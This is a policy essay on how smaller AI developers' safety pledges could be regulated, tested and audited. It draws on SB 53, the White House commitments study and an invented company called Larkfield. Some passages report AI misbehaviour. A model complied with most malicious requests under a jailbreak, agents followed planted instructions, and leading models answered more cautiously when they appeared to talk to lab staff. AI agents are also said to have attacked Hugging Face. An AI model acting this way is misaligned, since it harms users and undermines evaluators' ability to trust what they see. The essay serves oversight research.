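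California's legislators stated in SB 53 that they wanted to track the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They widened the exemption as the bill progressed. A California State Assembly committee analysis records that they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. OpenAI (2025) also urged the state, in an August 2025 letter, to exempt small developers and startups because it feared that rules such as a liability regime would push them out of California. In the same letter, OpenAI asked the state to treat developers that had signed the EU's Code as compliant, which would have helped OpenAI itself.

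One argument for exemption is that a framework, an audit and a lawyer cost roughly the same whether a company earns $5 million or $5 billion. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue, but it would be about 14 percent for Larkfield in its early days, when it earned $0.6 million a month. Exemption also lets regulators concentrate on the few companies most likely to reach a new danger first.

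SB 53 also supports the opposing case, acknowledging that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that the state may then need further legislation. Such models may already pose that risk for cyberattacks, now that Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched a leading closed model. Efficient training also weakens this compute threshold, as it does the EU's. With Magic's fifty-fold saving, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations for about $4.5 million and have no duties under any of the three state laws.

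Covering developers based on their models' capabilities would match the danger better, but it is harder to administer. A company wouldn't know whether the law applied until it had tested its model, and a company that did the testing poorly would get a low score and be exempt. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify it. Both considerations favour defining coverage by compute. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats which companies to cover as a choice California still has to make.

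It would be better to use compute to decide which developers must run cheap tests, and the results to decide which of them have further duties. A state could require every developer that trains a general model with more than 10^24 operations to run a short list of named benchmarks and publish the scores. Training at that scale costs over $2 million in computing, so the developer could afford something like Larkfield's $14,400 test budget, though finding 45 staff days would be harder. If the model stayed below a fixed danger level, the developer would have no further duties. The state would need the power to repeat the tests, since a careless or dishonest developer could otherwise exempt itself. It should also set fines as a share of revenue. Small protein and DNA models would still need a separate trigger, such as METR's condition on biological training data.

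## Whether outsiders can check a small developer's pledges

A broken pledge has consequences only if somebody notices. Checking can take five minutes on a company's website or several weeks inside its offices, depending on what the company promised.

| What checking takes | Example from a smaller developer | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public documents | G42's yearly transparency report | Whether it appeared, and when |
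| Running tests on an available model | Magic's trigger of 50 percent on LiveCodeBench | Whether a released model scores above it |
| Seeing records and systems, and talking to staff | G42's rule that nobody can access certain weights alone | Almost nothing without G42's help |
| Waiting for an event that may never come | Magic's promise to halt if its evaluations aren't ready | Whether the company has prepared to halt |

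Documents are the easiest thing for outsiders to check. They can even spot a change of policy if somebody has kept the old text. For example, anyone with both versions of Naver's framework can see that the quarterly evaluations are gone. But Stelling and colleagues note that without a change log and stated reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker promise. Larkfield, the invented company, could keep every old version on its website for almost nothing.

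A reader can see that a company has published a score but has to repeat the test to check it. LiveCodeBench, which Magic uses as one trigger for its policy, is public, so anyone with access to a Magic model can run it. However, the policy applies as soon as a training run ends, when only Magic has the model. The other trigger is a set of private benchmarks with undisclosed thresholds. Magic could meet either trigger months before outsiders could tell.

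Cohere's release rule requires a new version of a model to show no significant regressions from an earlier version in internal tests. If Cohere published both sets of scores with each release, readers could apply the rule themselves. Developers can often make a pledge easier to check by publishing the results it depends on. G42's rule about access to weights is harder to check, because an outsider would need the access logs and time with the engineers.

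A promise to halt is the hardest to check, because a company that has never halted may never have met the condition, or may have met it and carried on. An outsider has to establish both that a model crossed the threshold and that work then stopped. A public benchmark helps show whether a model crossed the threshold. To help show whether work stopped, the company could authorise its cloud provider to tell an auditor how much computing the company is using.

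A company can also rehearse stopping an update. Larkfield's safety lead could halt a minor one without warning while the outside reviewer watches how long the engineers take to stop and whether the chief executive interferes. A drill would show whether the stop works at all, though it is weak evidence of how people would behave with the company's survival at stake.

### The record so far

In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and said it would release a revised version within three months, but it missed that deadline. In July it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. xAI had promised in Seoul to report publicly on how it was carrying out its commitments. It published the revised framework and the model card in August, about six weeks after the model. Outsiders could see without special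 access that the documents were late, but they couldn't tell from a missing document whether xAI had skipped the tests or just hadn't written them up.

OpenAI has faced a similar complaint from the Midas Project, which says the company committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but failed to do so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

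The most systematic record covers an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 on subjects such as adversarial testing, protecting model weights and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the text of these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched what each company had itself published by the end of 2024 for evidence on each indicator. Two researchers scored every case separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

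| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

Companies generally scored higher on pledges whose promised actions are more public. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps market them. The average score was 34 percent for rewarding outsiders who report flaws and 17 percent for protecting model weights, where eleven companies, including Cohere and Inflection, scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent for weight security, but that figure doesn't fit the individual scores.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government. The highest average, 92 percent for marking AI-generated images and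 sound, is misleading because half the companies made no such models and mostly passed by default.

A zero in this study means the company published too little evidence, so it doesn't prove that the company broke a promise. Cohere published its safety framework, which includes security measures, a few weeks after the cut-off. Companies also have a fair reason to keep some security details private. Even so, each of the three indicators on protecting weights was met by at least one company's public documents, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

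Vague promises are also hard to check. The two researchers who did the scoring initially agreed on 363 of 480 cases, or about three in four, although both were reading the same kind of public documents. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on wording such as "empowering trust and safety teams". They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, and that companies report on each commitment, for example after six months.

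The scope of the later White House text would suit smaller developers well. The first seven signatories, including Inflection, made promises only about models more powerful than the industry's best. The version that Cohere and Stability AI signed two months later covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. Its promises therefore applied even to a company a year behind the leaders, which could say under the Seoul definition that it had promised nothing.

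Outsiders have more difficulty tracing what the four smaller developers with safety frameworks have done since publishing them. G42's framework dates from February 2025, so its first annual audit and transparency report were due around February 2026. But neither METR's list nor SaferAI's scores show whether G42 commissioned the audit, whether Magic finished its evaluations or what Cohere's outside testers found. In July 2026, Naver promised regular progress reports, but outsiders can't tell whether one is late unless Naver specifies how often it will publish them.

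G42 could also pay for an audit every year and keep the results to itself. A promise of an audit is much easier to check if the company also promises to publish the auditor's name, the date and the conclusion.

### Testing a model without the developer's help

Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model, whether or not its developer cooperates. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own servers.

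CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting past refusals), compared with 8 percent for the American models tested for comparison. On average, agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work.

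CAISI's tests are good measurements of how one version of a model behaves, but they can't show which tests DeepSeek ran before release, what it found or who approved the launch. CAISI ran the weights itself, so it also couldn't measure any filters on DeepSeek's own service. Some readers will distrust an American agency's comparison of American and Chinese models, but they can download the same weights and repeat the DeepSeek tests.

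Outside testing can also help people judge a developer's safety claim, as UK AISI's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro did after Moonshot had cut the model's hacking data. The weights were already public by then, so UK AISI could warn defenders but couldn't prevent the release.

Testing a closed model through the developer's service is less conclusive. The developer may recognise an evaluator's account and can change the model between tests. The model may also react to the evaluator. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that researchers at the nonprofit Transluce found that leading models behave differently depending on whom they appear to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab.

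A developer can remove one of these doubts without publishing its weights by publishing a cryptographic hash of the model file on release day. The hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, so an auditor who receives the file later can confirm that it is the same model. Larkfield could do the same for its test records, and an auditor could then detect any edits made after an accident. But the auditor couldn't tell from the hash whether Larkfield had recorded the results honestly in the first place.

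### What an auditor can see

Outsiders need access inside the company to check pledges about security, internal tests and unreleased models. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors mostly examine a particular system and take much of the company's information on trust. At the next, they see more private information and look at the company as a whole. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest.

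The proposal covers only closed models no more than a year behind the best, so it leaves out many smaller developers. The lowest level would cost an estimated $300,000 or more, which would exclude many others. A narrow check of one pledge can cost far less. Suppose Larkfield says it gave its model five attempts at each of 40 cyber tasks, 200 in all, and a reviewer reads 30 of the records at random. If the company misreported 20 attempts, the reviewer has about a 97 percent chance of picking at least one of them. At 20 minutes a record, the reading takes ten hours. Billed as two days at the rate assumed earlier, that would cost perhaps $3,000.

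This kind of sampling is good at finding widespread misreporting but can easily miss a few crucial changes. If Larkfield had altered only two records, the chance of picking at least one of them would be about 28 percent. The reviewer also has to recognise a false record, and can't sample attempts that the company deleted. It would help to read every attempt that succeeded or ended in an error, and to ask the engineers what they left out.

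Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily", because a million documents can be as useless as none. That access is easier to get at a small company. A reviewer could interview all three of Larkfield's safety staff in a day and most of the company in a week or two.

### Who pays, and who keeps the auditor honest

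A company usually pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset it. Even an auditor that charges nothing may need the company's resources. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR also used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. The credits alone were worth about 28 times Larkfield's whole testing budget for a release.

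Auditors who work among a company's staff can also gradually lose their independence. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to what the companies' own risk teams have. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The danger may be greater in an office of 40 people, where the auditor would eat lunch with everyone they review. Short visits and a new auditor every few years would reduce the danger.

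Control over publication matters as much as payment. None of the twelve frameworks SaferAI scored contains a promise to let outside evaluators report without interference. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on terms a smaller developer could copy. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say that material had been redacted and whether any findings depended heavily on it.

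METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. A published disagreement like this is some evidence that the reviewer was independent. Chiodo objects to any right to redact, and a company could certainly abuse one, but a reviewer of biology tests will sometimes see details that nobody should publish.

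There are also too few auditors. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, says very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved. Demand is about to rise. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits. A bill in Massachusetts would add independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months.

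People also disagree about which evaluators to trust. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, notes that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worked on AI risk. California is trying to settle the question with two laws, which its governor signed in September, that set criteria for independent verifiers and create a register of AI auditors by January 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Only registered auditors will then be able to carry out audits that companies need in order to comply with state law. A voluntary review of Larkfield's framework would probably fall outside that rule, so customers would have to judge the reviewer for themselves.

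Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for auditing, at least on loss of control. Companies rarely make structured claims that someone could prove or disprove, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might undermine human control. On this view, an auditor who approves a company's overall safety may only be adding their opinion to the company's. The objection is much weaker for narrow promises, because an auditor doesn't need a theory of AI risk to check whether Larkfield made five attempts at each task.

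### What a management certificate covers

A small company may prefer a certificate, which is more familiar to customers. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023 for how organisations manage their AI work, requires a policy, assigned responsibilities, assessments of risks and effects, internal audits and regular management reviews. A certification firm inspects these arrangements, and a certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly follow-up visits.

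For Larkfield, a certificate would be decent evidence that someone is responsible for risk, that a written process exists, and that the company can produce records of following it. All three are achievements for a company of 40 people. But the standard sets no capability threshold and requires no particular biology or cyber test. A certifier doesn't have to find out what the model can do, and a firm that only uses other companies' AI can earn the same certificate as one that trains its own.

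The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a customer should ask for the scope and the list of controls the company applied or left out. If the scope covers a customer chatbot but not model training, the certificate is nearly irrelevant to a safety framework.

Outsiders also need a reason to trust the certifiers. Writing about the White House agreement in *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules on who may do this work. The question is still fair, because certification firms compete for clients too and an accreditation body has to check them.

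### Cheaper ways to check

A standard reporting form would take the least work. For each release, a developer could list the tests it ran, the scores, the number of attempts, the token limit, the tools and whether the tested version refused requests. The form could also include the model's hash and any promised tests the developer skipped. Larkfield already collects nearly all of this, so filling in the form might take a day. A company could still enter false figures, but blank fields would be obvious. Researchers could also compare dozens of developers without interpreting policy documents written in different styles.

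Small developers could also share auditors through a common fund. In a hypothetical example, if ten developers each paid $50,000 a year and auditors charged $1,500 a day, the fund could buy about 333 days of work a year, or 33 for each company. If the fund chose and assigned the auditors, no company could dismiss one for an unwelcome report. But members would have to trust the fund with commercial secrets, and a company that disliked its audit results could leave. Investors or customers could discourage companies from leaving by requiring membership in their contracts.

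Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a similar idea, an industry body that would test advanced models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). One template for it is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry oversees its own brokers. Such a body could spare small developers the cost of designing tests. But it could also set requirements that suit its richest members, so smaller companies would need a say in its rules, and its fees would need to rise with revenue.

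Governments can test models without depending on fees from developers, but they have concentrated on the most capable ones. Under a US order of June 2026, the government asks companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to qualify, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. A model less capable than the leading ones may never qualify, even if it exceeds a fixed danger level.

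Random checks would reach more companies for the same money. If a public institute repeated the tests of three out of 30 small developers each year, and each round cost about as much as Larkfield's $14,400, the direct costs would be $43,200 a year plus staff time. Any one company would have a 59 percent chance of going five years without a check, so the checks would be a weak deterrent. They would deter more if the institute published every result and checked companies near a danger level more often. The institute would need access to closed models, which a voluntary scheme can't guarantee.

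It would be sensible to start with the form and random checks, and save full audits for developers whose scores approach a danger level. Public money makes the most sense for those audits, because most of the people a dangerous model could harm are not the developer's customers.

### Harder to verify, or less watched

Much of the difference between large and small developers comes from how much attention outsiders pay to them. The Midas Project has gone through OpenAI's documents line by line, reporters cover every new policy at Anthropic, and METR's staff have spent weeks on both companies' internal evidence. Finding out whether G42's yearly report exists takes far less work, but fewer people have a reason to try. In the White House study, members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent and the other companies averaged 41 percent. Some of that gap may exist because the members have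 staff who write public reports, rather than because they behave better.

A small developer is easier to check than a large one in several respects. It may have one main model, a few training runs a year and a staff small enough to interview. Its model is often cheaper to test, and if the weights are public, outsiders can start testing it on the day of release.

Internal conduct is harder for outsiders to check at a small developer than at a large one. At a large lab, a broken safety promise usually passes through several teams, any of which might object, leave a written record or talk to a reporter. At Larkfield, the chief executive and two engineers could agree to skip a test, and nobody else might know. More outside attention wouldn't fix that, so the company would have to create the evidence itself by logging its tests automatically and giving a reviewer access before any problem arises.
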